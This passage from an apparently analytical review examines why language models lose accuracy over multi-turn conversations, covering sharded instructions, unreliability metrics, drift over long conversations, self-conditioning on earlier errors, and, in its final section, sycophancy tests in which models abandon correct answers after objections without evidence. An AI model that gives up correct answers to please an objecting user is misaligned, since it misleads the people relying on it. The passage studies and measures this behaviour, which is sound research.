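These rules give the model several attempts at a right-or-wrong task in a conversation but only one in a single message, which should raise the conversational score. Other rules put the model at a disadvantage, because its instructions don't mention that more information is coming, and it gets no further chance to answer if it responds to the last shard with a question. The researchers inspected 200 simulated conversations and found that simulator errors had disadvantaged the model in less than 2 percent.

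### Ruling out rewording

The conversation changes both the wording of the original instruction and the number of turns, so Laban and colleagues used three conditions to separate the two effects. In the full condition, the model receives the original instruction. In the concatenated condition, it receives all the shards at once as a bulleted list. In the sharded condition, it receives them over several turns.

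The concatenated prompt keeps the wording of the shards but puts it all in one turn. If splitting the instruction had lost information or made it harder to understand, scores would have fallen in this condition too. They fell only slightly, to an average of about 95 percent of full scores, while sharded scores averaged 61 percent. The table gives the average for each task, calculated from the published scores of the individual models.

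| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Tool calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Maths problems | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

For database queries, rewording accounts for about 7 of the 52 points lost. It matters more for weak models. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the same task fell from 64.1 to 47.7 when the shards were given in one turn and to 25.9 when they were given over several, so rewording accounts for more than two-fifths of its loss.

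The 95 percent figure is partly a result of the selection rule, which had already excluded instructions on which performance dropped sharply after rewording. This strengthens the comparison with the sharded condition, but the figure doesn't estimate how much rewording lowers performance in general. The simulated user also rewords each shard a second time, and the concatenated prompt doesn't include this second rewording.

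### Results for 15 models

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 600 instructions. They ran each instruction ten times in each condition at a temperature of 1, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Every model scored lower in the sharded condition than in the full one on every task, except that Cohere's Command A scored about the same in both on table captions (27.9 against 27.7).

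The paper reports the size of the drop inconsistently. Its introduction gives average scores of 90 percent for a single message and 65 percent for a conversation, but its results for individual models average about 66 and 39 across the six tasks. The individual results do support the abstract's figure of a 39 percent average relative loss.

Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 each lost 38 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 36 percent. Reasoning models did no better, with o3 losing 36 percent and DeepSeek-R1 losing 39 percent.

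In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers spread 31 instructions over two to eight messages. Both models were much less reliable with two messages than with one, and adding more messages had no major further effect.

The type of task matters more. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, neither model translated it noticeably worse than when given the whole document at once. A translator can add each new pair of sentences to the existing text, whereas in the problem about Jay's snowballs, learning that they melt changes the entire answer.

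### What the unreliability score measures

To describe how performance fell, Laban and colleagues calculated two figures for each instruction from its ten runs. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

A = P₉₀(S)

U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)

Aptitude was 16 percent lower on average in the sharded condition than in the full condition, and unreliability was 112 percent higher. In conversations, a model's good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The researchers conclude that the decline in conversation is mostly a loss of reliability rather than aptitude.

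The formula doesn't separate the two well when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Under linear interpolation, the usual way to calculate percentiles, the 90th percentile of ten scores lies a tenth of the way from the second-highest score to the highest, and the 10th percentile lies nine-tenths of the way from the lowest to the second-lowest. If a correct answer scores 100 and a wrong one 0, only a few results are possible.

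| Correct runs out of ten | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

A model that solves a problem in two runs out of ten gets the maximum aptitude score, and the same unreliability score as a model that solves it in eight. The average results below assume that each run has the same chance of success, independently of the others.

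| Chance of success per run | Expected aptitude | Expected unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 12 |
| 90% | 100 | 30 |
| 80% | 100 | 65 |
| 60% | 100 | 96 |
| 50% | 99 | 98 |
| 20% | 65 | 65 |
| 5% | 12 | 12 |

Suppose a multi-turn conversation lowers a model's chance of success on every problem from 95 to 60 percent. Its aptitude score stays at 100 even though the model has become worse at every problem, while its unreliability score rises from 12 to 96. If its chance of success then fell to 5 percent, its unreliability score would return to 12.

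This helps explain why unreliability was similar for strong and weak models in conversation. Their success rates on many problems were probably no longer near 0% or 100%, and the formula gives nearly the same result across a wide range in between. The formula works better for captions and summaries, whose scores vary continuously, but these are only two of the six tasks.

Laban and colleagues describe a model that always solves nine problems out of ten in a single message but averages 60 percent in conversation. If it always solved six of the problems in conversation and never the other four, its aptitude would fall to 60 and its unreliability would stay at zero. Measured aptitude fell only slightly, so this isn't the usual pattern. Models can still solve most of the problems in conversation, but they do so less often. Trying again is therefore worthwhile, at least for someone who can recognise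 a correct answer. But on right-or-wrong tasks, a loss of reliability in this sense is just a lower success rate on each problem.

Runs in the full condition repeat an identical prompt, so their differences are run-to-run noise. In the sharded condition, the simulated user may change the wording and order each time, so some of the added unreliability is sensitivity to those changes.

### Temperature zero

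Laban and colleagues also tested whether making sampling less random would solve the problem. They ran 40 instructions from the four tasks graded as right or wrong 20 times each, with separate temperature settings for the model and the simulated user. The table shows average unreliability.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full, model at 1 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| Full, model at 0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
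| Sharded, model at 1, user at 1 | 49.8 | 41.0 |
| Sharded, model at 0, user at 1 | 51.0 | 31.8 |
| Sharded, model at 0, user at 0 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

Setting the model's temperature to 0 removed most of the variation when the task was given in a single message. Over several turns, while the simulated user's messages still varied, it reduced the variation somewhat for GPT-4o and not at all for GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o-mini stayed at temperature 0 and the simulated user's temperature was lowered, the model's unreliability fell from 51.0 to 30.5, so much of its variation had come from the simulated user.

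Unreliability stayed near 30 even with both temperatures set to 0. A few arithmetic differences between runs remain at that setting, and one changed token in an early reply can lead the user to respond differently, which changes the rest of the conversation. With 20 runs, the formula gives only 0, 10 or 100 for each problem, so a score of 30 means that roughly three in ten problems had between 3 and 17 correct runs.

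### Four proposed causes

The researchers looked for explanations in the logs and proposed four.

Models often answer before they have enough information. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations averaged 31 points when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns and 64 when it first did so in the last fifth. In the snowball problem, a model that answers early has to assume something about the rate, the target or the melting.

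Models also rely too much on their earlier attempts. The final answers in sharded conversations were 20 to 300 percent longer than single-message answers, depending on the task. Even the correct programs were 27 percent longer. Laban and colleagues believe the extra material includes assumptions the model made early and never removed.

Information from the middle of a conversation has less influence. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at every turn. At turn 8, 20 percent of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8 percent to documents from turn 2.

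The last proposed cause is long replies, which tend to introduce more assumptions. When a model ran the same instruction several times, the runs with the longest replies scored lower than those with the shortest on five of the six tasks. For database queries, the runs with the longest replies averaged 31 points, compared with 44 for those with the shortest.

All of this evidence is correlational. The comparison of early and late attempts mixes easy and hard problems, and a model may be more likely to wait when a problem obviously lacks information. The comparison of long and short replies is stronger because it holds the instruction and the model fixed. But replies may get longer because the conversation has already gone wrong. To establish a cause, a researcher has to change one part of the conversation and see whether the score changes.

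### Restating earlier information

In one such change, Laban and colleagues repeated what the user had already said. In one version, the user restates everything in an extra final message. In the other, each new message also repeats all the earlier ones. The table gives average scores on the four tasks scored as right or wrong.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Restated at the end | Restated every turn |
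|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

A final restatement recovered 44 percent of the gap between the full and sharded scores for GPT-4o-mini and 52 percent for GPT-4o. Restating at every turn recovered 31 and 18 percent, respectively. The final restatement is less practical, because a chat program can't predict which turn will be the last. It also gives the model one more attempt.

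After the final restatement, the model has all the information in the concatenated prompt, in nearly the same form. GPT-4o-mini still scored 18 points lower than it did with that prompt, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. This remaining loss probably comes from the earlier conversation, since forgotten information can't explain it. That conversation is still part of the input and includes the model's own wrong answers. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask for a summary of their requirements and paste it into a new conversation.

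### Removing the model's own replies

A restatement leaves the model's earlier replies in place. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested what happens without them. Three models worked through 48 of Laban's maths problems, each split into four to nine messages. At every turn, one version of the conversation contained the user's messages and the model's replies, and the other contained only the user's messages, with the same wording and order.

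| Model | Solved with its own replies | Solved without them | Solved only without | Solved only with | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 | 12 | 2 | 0.026 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 | 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.063 | 0.354 | 16 | 2 | 0.004 |

GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B did significantly better without their own replies. Llama-4 Scout's result was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that the replies are harmless, because just seven problems had different outcomes in the two versions, and the model did better without its replies on six of them.

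GPT-4o-mini scored 0.896 without its replies, about the same as its 88.1 percent in Laban's full condition for maths. The two studies used different selections of problems and instructions, but the similarity suggests that the model's own replies caused most of its drop in score on these problems.

In Mistral-7B, the harm came from repeating an earlier response rather than defending a wrong answer. Şenol required every reply to end with either a final answer or a statement that the model needed more information. When its earlier replies were included, Mistral-7B often kept asking for more information at the last turn, when it already had everything it needed. The requirement may have helped the other models by giving them an alternative to guessing. With their own replies included, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout scored 10 and 18 points higher, respectively, than in Laban's sharded maths conversations.

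The experiment measures the overall effect of keeping the replies, which also make the input longer. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at length in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. In 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in real conversations, another model detected an error or habit carried over from an earlier reply. In one example, the user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting from the old code, which introduced a bug.

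For 96 of these cases, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the response again. The judge found no carried-over errors in the new responses. This is good evidence that length alone doesn't produce such errors. But an error can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there, and some of the flagged errors might have disappeared on a second run with the original replies. The test also doesn't show that the new responses were better overall.

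Removing earlier replies causes problems when the user refers to them. "The second one is not working", for example, makes no sense without the list it refers to. Huang and colleagues compared responses with and without the earlier replies in 350 real conversations, using GPT-5 as a judge. By their criterion, leaving out the replies maintained quality for only one of four models, while replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary maintained it for three. Leaving out the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy on Laban's sharded maths problems, where later messages rarely depend on earlier replies.

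The average benefit is much smaller across a wider range of tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used all six of Laban's tasks and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, at temperature 0. They replayed 2,973 completed conversations, keeping the user's messages unchanged but replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the original reply's length, so shortening the input didn't cause the improvement.

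The choice of tasks probably explains some of the difference from Şenol's result, since Şenol used only maths. The replay method may also hide part of the benefit. Laban's simulated user adapts its messages to the conversation, so a recorded message may answer a question from the model. Once "Acknowledged" has replaced that question, the answer is harder to interpret. Şenol's design avoids this problem because the user's messages never depended on the model's replies.

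Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had scored worse than the single-message version, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model regenerate everything after it. In 63.7 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. On right-or-wrong tasks, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4 percent of the conversations.

Those shares need to be compared with the success rate of unedited replays, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and had selected conversations that went badly. If an unedited replay succeeded 10 percent of the time, six independent replays would include at least one success 47 percent of the time. The actual replay success rate at temperature 0 may be lower, but without unedited replays we can't tell how many of the successes came from the replacements.

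### Newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy when a task is given over several turns. Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10 to 20 percent.

The true improvement may be smaller. The Decoder describes the new loss as the difference between the sharded and concatenated conditions, whereas the original 39 percent loss was the difference between sharded and full. The older models lost about 36 percent relative to the concatenated condition.

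Li's team likewise found that the size of the loss depends on both the task and the model, and that a high score on single messages doesn't predict a small loss in conversation. About a third of the combinations of instruction and model (977 of 2,989) showed a clear loss and were included in the team's analysis of such conversations. On right-or-wrong tasks, a clear loss meant that the model succeeded with a single message and failed in conversation. Because clear losses were this common, the average gain of 0.027 from neutral replies probably recovered only a small part of the loss.

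*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares full and sharded questions in systems that search documents before answering. It tests several search methods and finds an average loss with sharded questions for all of them. Some of that loss occurs during the search, because a question split into fragments can return different documents even when its meaning is the same. Evaluators therefore have to check which documents the search returned in each condition before attributing the whole gap to the language model.

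## Accuracy over long conversations

If a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly at the start of a conversation and 60 percent at turn 30, the long conversation may have made it less accurate, or the questions at turn 30 may be harder. People often ask simple questions first and then follow up on whatever remains unclear. Later answers may also depend on more of what came before, and the conversations that last 30 turns may be the ones about the hardest problems. An evaluator has to rule out these explanations before treating a fall in accuracy as evidence of drift.

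Laban and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the same task in one message and in several, but their conversations were short. In longer ones, an evaluator can set the difficulty of every question in advance, or ask the same question at the same turn after two different histories and compare the answers. Comparing histories is the stronger method because it holds both the question and its position constant.

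### A hundred turns of record-keeping

Şenol used both methods in a second study, with conversations of 100 turns. Each conversation is about a budget ledger, stock in several warehouses, the volumes in laboratory containers or a chain of project milestones. In every turn, the user reports events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asks a question about the current state. Turn 7 might report that warehouse B received 40 crates of a part, and turn 8 might ask how many crates of that part are now there. A program called a solver keeps the true record and calculates the exact answer at every turn.

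Şenol controlled difficulty with 12 levels. Each step between levels changes one thing: the number of quantities in the question, the number of events per turn, the number of irrelevant sentences or the complexity of the events. Single-turn tests then showed which levels were easy (accuracy of 0.75 to 0.92), medium or hard (0.35 to 0.65) for each model. Some conversations stayed easy or hard throughout, while others changed level on a schedule.

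Three models went through 30 conversations each under two conditions. In one, the model received the full conversation history. In the other, it received only the current message and a state summary that the solver wrote. For the warehouses, this summary gave the current stock. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
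|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

With the full history, accuracy fell sharply even when the questions stayed easy. After turn 20 in those conversations, it was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary. In other conversations, the questions went from easy to hard and back to easy. When the easy questions returned, accuracy recovered with the summary but not with the full history.

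Şenol also compared accuracy between the two halves of each conversation at the same level of the ladder, and found it 0.118 lower in the second half. This understates the loss, because most of it happened within the first twenty turns and so lowered the first half's average too.

### Length, accumulated state and earlier errors

The ladder keeps each new question equally difficult, but later answers can require more calculation. The stock in warehouse B depends on at most five turns of deliveries and transfers at turn 5, but may depend on 80 at turn 80. With the summary, the model doesn't have to do this arithmetic. The summary also cuts the prompt at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred and removes the model's earlier mistakes. As Şenol acknowledges, the experiment can't show whether length, accumulated state or earlier errors caused the collapse, because the summary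 changes all three at once.

Errors carried over from earlier turns could make accuracy fall quickly even if the model never became worse at any single step. Suppose a model keeps a running total by adjusting its last answer, makes each adjustment correctly 90 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake. After twenty turns, its total is right only about 12 percent of the time, because it is usually adjusting a total that was already wrong.

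The 100-turn study did not include three other versions of the history that would help separate the causes. An evaluator could put all the events up to turn 80 in a single message, followed by the same question, to measure the effect of the accumulated work without a conversation. Keeping the user's messages but deleting the model's replies, as in Şenol's shorter study, would show the effect of those replies. Replacing the replies with correct ones would show the effect of their errors.

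Some evidence suggests that length alone doesn't make models lose simple information. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules, such as a project's codename, followed by up to 200 messages that each contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text. After each message, the model had to summarise the conversation or answer a question that depended on the facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right after 142 turns and roughly 85,000 words of distraction, when the researchers stopped for lack of time. The DeepSeek model had all 12 right at turn 200.

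The test's difficulty was constant but very low, since the facts never changed and the models had nothing to calculate. GPT-4o often restated the facts word for word, so it could copy them from its last reply instead of finding them 100 turns back. Because the models made no mistakes on the facts, they had no errors of their own to repeat. The researchers seem to have run only one conversation per model. Ma and Liu warn that reasoning may suffer where recall doesn't. They cite an experiment by Du and colleagues in which longer inputs lowered accuracy by 14 to 85 percent, even though the models could retrieve all the information they needed.

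Şenol's results may not apply to the strongest models. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B were well behind the best systems of 2026, and the calibration tends to exclude stronger models because one that answers almost every single-turn question correctly has no hard level on the ladder. For example, Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, was too accurate even on Şenol's reserve levels. Such a model might still lose track of a ledger over 100 turns, but testing this would require a harder ladder.

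### When later questions are harder

In some tests, the task grows with the conversation. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, gave four open-weight models 816 logic, scheduling and seating puzzles. Each puzzle lasts four to ten turns, and each turn adds one to three constraints. After every turn, the model must give a complete arrangement that satisfies all the constraints so far, and a solver checks it. In one puzzle, the user said at turn 1 that Karen must have seat 3, but at turn 4 Qwen3-8B put her in seat 4.

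OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave a valid arrangement 93 percent of the time at turn one and 40 percent at turn ten. These figures come from the most accurate of Kawada's four methods, in which the solver reports any problems to the model and the model can retry up to twice. At turn ten, the model retained 43 percent of its turn-one accuracy with this help and 30 percent without it.

This decline doesn't establish drift, because an answer at turn ten has to satisfy about ten times as many constraints as one at turn one. Suppose the model always has a 93 percent chance of satisfying each turn's constraints, independently of the others. It would then satisfy all ten turns' constraints 0.93¹⁰, or 48 percent, of the time. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 72 to 6 percent, and the same calculation gives 4 percent. This estimate is crude because real constraints interact, but it accounts for most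 of the decline without assuming any loss of ability during the conversation. A fair test would compare the turn-ten scores with scores for the same constraints given in a single message.

Kawada interprets the remaining errors as forgetting. After the retries, 98 to 100 percent of the wrong answers broke a constraint on the system's list, even though the listed constraints did not contradict each other. Kawada calls this "satisfiable drift", but the term describes a kind of wrong answer rather than a change over time. The system gives the model the list at each turn, so a model that breaks a listed constraint may have failed to solve the puzzle rather than forgotten the rule.

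The list of constraints also helped much less than Şenol's state summary. Adding the list without the retries changed average accuracy by between −3.0 and +2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. One likely reason is that Şenol's summary contains the result of the earlier work, such as the current stock, whereas Kawada's list contains only the rules. The model still has to find an arrangement that fits them. Kawada's list could also contain mistakes, because a language model extracted the constraints from the conversation. A summary that a model writes for itself could contain mistakes too, and Şenol expects it to work less well than the solver's summary.

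Questions can also get harder as a real conversation goes on. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) took 238 exchanges between patients and verified medical professionals on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs and asked five models the patients' questions in order. GPT-4o compared each reply with the physician's and scored it 0, 50 or 100. The researchers then repeated the test with the physicians' replies in the history instead of each model's own.

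| Model | First question | Third question, own replies in history | Third question, physicians' replies in history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline comes from harder follow-up questions. If the models' own mistakes had caused it, the physicians' replies should have restored most of the lost accuracy. With those replies, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama scored even lower, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly, and Gemini's gain was not statistically significant.

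The patients wrote their follow-up questions after reading the physician's advice, so in the ordinary test some questions may refer to things the model never told them. Using the physicians' replies also corrects this mismatch. Scores still stayed low, which supports the researchers' conclusion.

However, a follow-up may get a low score because it is hard to guess what the physician chose to add. A patient might write only "That makes sense", and the model gets full marks only if it includes any safety advice the physician gave in the next reply. Physicians' replies averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so a history of short replies may also have led the models to answer more briefly and leave out required points. This could explain why three scores fell further.

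### Errors that lead to more errors

Munnangi and Savage also found that errors came in runs. After a wrong answer, GPT-5 got the next question wrong 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent after a fully correct answer. They interpret this as one error leading to another, but differences between conversations can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of questions wrong in the hardest 12 percent of conversations and 4 percent wrong in the rest, and no answer affects the next. The model would be wrong 42 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 7 percent after a right one.

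A researcher can show that errors cause further errors only by deliberately putting errors into the conversation history. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of its five-letter words. At each turn, the user sends one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

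The researchers measured turn accuracy, the share of turns in which the model changes the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. A mistake therefore counts only once, whereas in Şenol's study a single mistake could make many later answers wrong.

If errors were independent and accuracy per step stayed constant at p, a model would have an even chance of completing H = ln 0.5 / ln p steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999.

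In the experiment, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but accuracy per step didn't stay constant. By turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its conversations. Turn accuracy also fell as the conversations went on.

To find out why accuracy falls over long conversations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which the researchers attribute to the length of the conversation. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect with a correct history, but the larger the share of errors in the history, the less accurate they became too.

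The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to the model's tendency to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a history full of mistakes, the most probable continuation may be another mistake. The evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones is strong because the histories differ in their error rate but have the same number of turns and the same format.

Turning on thinking mode removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models in these tests. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may start each turn almost fresh. For models without a thinking mode, removing earlier history reduced self-conditioning. Prompting them to reason step by step did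 not prevent it, and prompting them to check their answers did not fully solve it.

None of Şenol's three models was a reasoning model, so self-conditioning may have contributed to their collapse. But it can't explain every drop in performance during a conversation, because reasoning models such as o3 declined as much as the others when Laban and colleagues split tasks across several turns.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers newer reasoning models could add in reply to a single message. GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. These results measure how long a task a model can complete within one reply, not its accuracy over many turns.

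### Does drift level off?

Self-conditioning can raise a model's error rate without leading to complete failure. Suppose a model's chance of error at each turn is 2 percent plus 0.8 times the share of errors in its history. The error rate starts at 2 percent and rises towards 10 percent. It levels off there because the chance of a new error, 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.10, matches the share of errors in the history.

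Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift generally settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They measure it by comparing the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, at each turn. If q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, and p(y) is the probability that the reference gives to it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

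D = Σᵧ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. The researchers describe its change from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where gₜ is a systematic change that depends on the current divergence, ηₜ is random noise of limited size, and δₜ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the user's goal. If gₜ lowers D when it is high and raises it when it is low, D will tend towards some level D*. Suppose each turn multiplies the distance from D* by a factor λ between 0 and 1, and the noise never exceeds ε. Then, without reminders,

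|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + ε / (1 − λ)

The starting distance matters less as t grows, and D eventually fluctuates within ε / (1 − λ) of D*. This result assumes that something pulls D back towards D*, and only experiments can show whether that happens in real conversations.

In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to follow fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. The other experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations in which the tested models played the customer. Divergence fluctuated in both experiments but didn't rise steadily. In τ-bench, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 percent and raised another model's ratings of the replies by 16 to 27 percent.

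To test for a pull towards D*, the researchers fitted the line ΔD = a + bD to the change in divergence after each turn. All six slopes were negative, meaning that a high divergence tended to be followed by a fall, and they interpret this as evidence of a restoring force. Five of the slopes were between −0.96 and −1.43. However, noise around a fixed average also gives a slope of about −1, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a more ordinary one. Slopes near −1 are therefore consistent with divergence staying at a stable level, but they don't show that anything pulls the conversation back after a real deviation.

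Even a divergence that grows forever can produce a negative slope. If D rose by 0.5 every turn, with independent noise of standard deviation 2, the slope over eight turns would be about −0.8. The sixth slope in the study, −2.44, is inconsistent with settling, because with a slope below −2 each swing around D* would be larger than the one before.

Eight turns are also too few to distinguish a slow approach to a stable level from a steady rise. If D covers a tenth of the remaining distance to D* at each turn, it has covered 57 percent of the distance after eight turns and 99.5 percent after 50. KL divergence also doesn't measure error, since a reply can differ from GPT-4.1's in style and still be correct, or match it and be wrong. Dongre and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy for drift and don't treat GPT-4.1 as ground truth.

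A more informative test would plot average accuracy by turn over many long conversations of constant difficulty. The loss over each successive block of ten turns should shrink towards zero if accuracy is settling, and stay about the same if the decline is steady. The level at which accuracy flattens also matters, because accuracy can't fall below zero and every decline must eventually flatten. The curves in Şenol's study flatten after about turn 20, but at an accuracy of around 0.1, which could hardly fall further. GPT-5's medical scores flatten at a much higher level, with 59.0 on the third question and 61.4 on the fourth to sixth, but the second figure comes only from longer conversations.

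An evaluator could test directly for a restoring force by disturbing some of the conversations. For example, a program could replace the model's replies at turns 30 to 34 with wrong answers and then let the conversation continue normally. If accuracy drops and then returns to the level of the undisturbed conversations, the model can recover from errors. If accuracy stays lower, the earlier flat curve was not evidence of such recovery.

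## Changes in stated answers, instructions and persona during a conversation

A model can change its answer to the same question simply because the user objects. For example, a model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia may switch to Sydney after two complaints. Over a longer conversation, a model may also stop following the instructions it received at the start, or express different opinions.

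### When a change of answer is justified

A change in a model's answer is justified if the user has given the model a reason for it, such as a new measurement, a flaw in its working or a correction to the question, but not if the user has only repeated an objection, expressed displeasure or claimed authority. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate.

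The boundary can be unclear because an ordinary objection is some evidence that the answer was wrong. Suppose a model answers 73 percent of questions correctly, and users object three times as often to its wrong answers as to its right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right falls to 47 percent. The model then has good reason to check its work, but on a four-option multiple-choice test, its original answer may still be the most likely to be correct.

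An evaluator can control for this by sending the same objections to right and wrong answers. If *a* is the share of right answers that the model abandons and *c* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then *c* − *a* measures how well it tells the two apart. This score is zero both for a model that never changes its answers (*a* = *c* = 0) and for one that reverses every true-or-false answer when challenged (*a* = *c* = 1).

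Two more conditions make the results easier to interpret. Repeating the question without an objection shows how many answers change through run-to-run noise or repetition alone. Supplying a genuine correction shows whether the model still responds to evidence.

### Eight rounds of objections

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, tested six models on 700 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as history, science and common sense. After a model's first answer, a program sent eight follow-up messages, none of which contained evidence. One asked "Are you sure?" and another told the model to think again. Others suggested a wrong answer, expressed hurt feelings, insulted the model, claimed expertise or appealed to majority opinion. The last pretended to agree with the model while naming a wrong answer.

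In one experiment, the program sent the same message eight times. In another, it sent all eight messages in one conversation. The researchers followed only questions that the model had answered correctly at first, so any change to a different option was an error. As a result, a model that ignored every objection, including valid ones, would get a perfect score.

### Giving early rounds more weight

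To summarise each conversation, Li and colleagues introduced position-weighted consistency (PWC). If sᵢ is 1 when the model keeps its correct answer and 0 when it doesn't, then

PWC = Σᵢ sᵢ γⁱ

where i is 0 for the first follow-up, 1 for the second and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and ½. The researchers used 0.45, so the first three rounds have weights of 1, 0.45 and 0.2025. Over eight rounds, the maximum score is about 1.82.

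| Conversation | Average accuracy | PWC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in every round | 100% | 1.82 |
| Wrong only in rounds 7 and 8 | 75% | 1.80 |
| Correct only in round 1 | 12.5% | 1.00 |
| Wrong only in rounds 1 and 2 | 75% | 0.37 |

Because γ is less than ½, each round counts for more than all the later rounds combined. A model that keeps its answer in the first round and then gives seven wrong answers therefore scores higher than one that gives two wrong answers and then answers correctly in every remaining round.

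Li and colleagues chose this weighting because they believe early changes can have more severe consequences in fields such as medicine. But a user who keeps asking will often act on the last answer. A model that changes to a wrong answer in round 8 loses only 0.004 points, so an evaluator should also report accuracy in the final round.

The table shows the results of the experiment with eight different messages. The researchers give initial accuracies for four of the models, and we can calculate those of the other two from the PWC scores and the accuracy in each round.

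| Model | Initial accuracy | Average accuracy after objections | Share of correct answers kept | PWC | Average round of first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 91% | 1.69 | 6.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 73% | 61% | 83% | 1.64 | 6.02 |
| Mistral Large | about 65% | 50% | 77% | 1.53 | 5.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 63% | 74% | 1.51 | 4.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 42% | 64% | 1.45 | 4.59 |
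| Gemini 1.5 Flash | about 70% | 42% | 60% | 1.25 | 3.88 |

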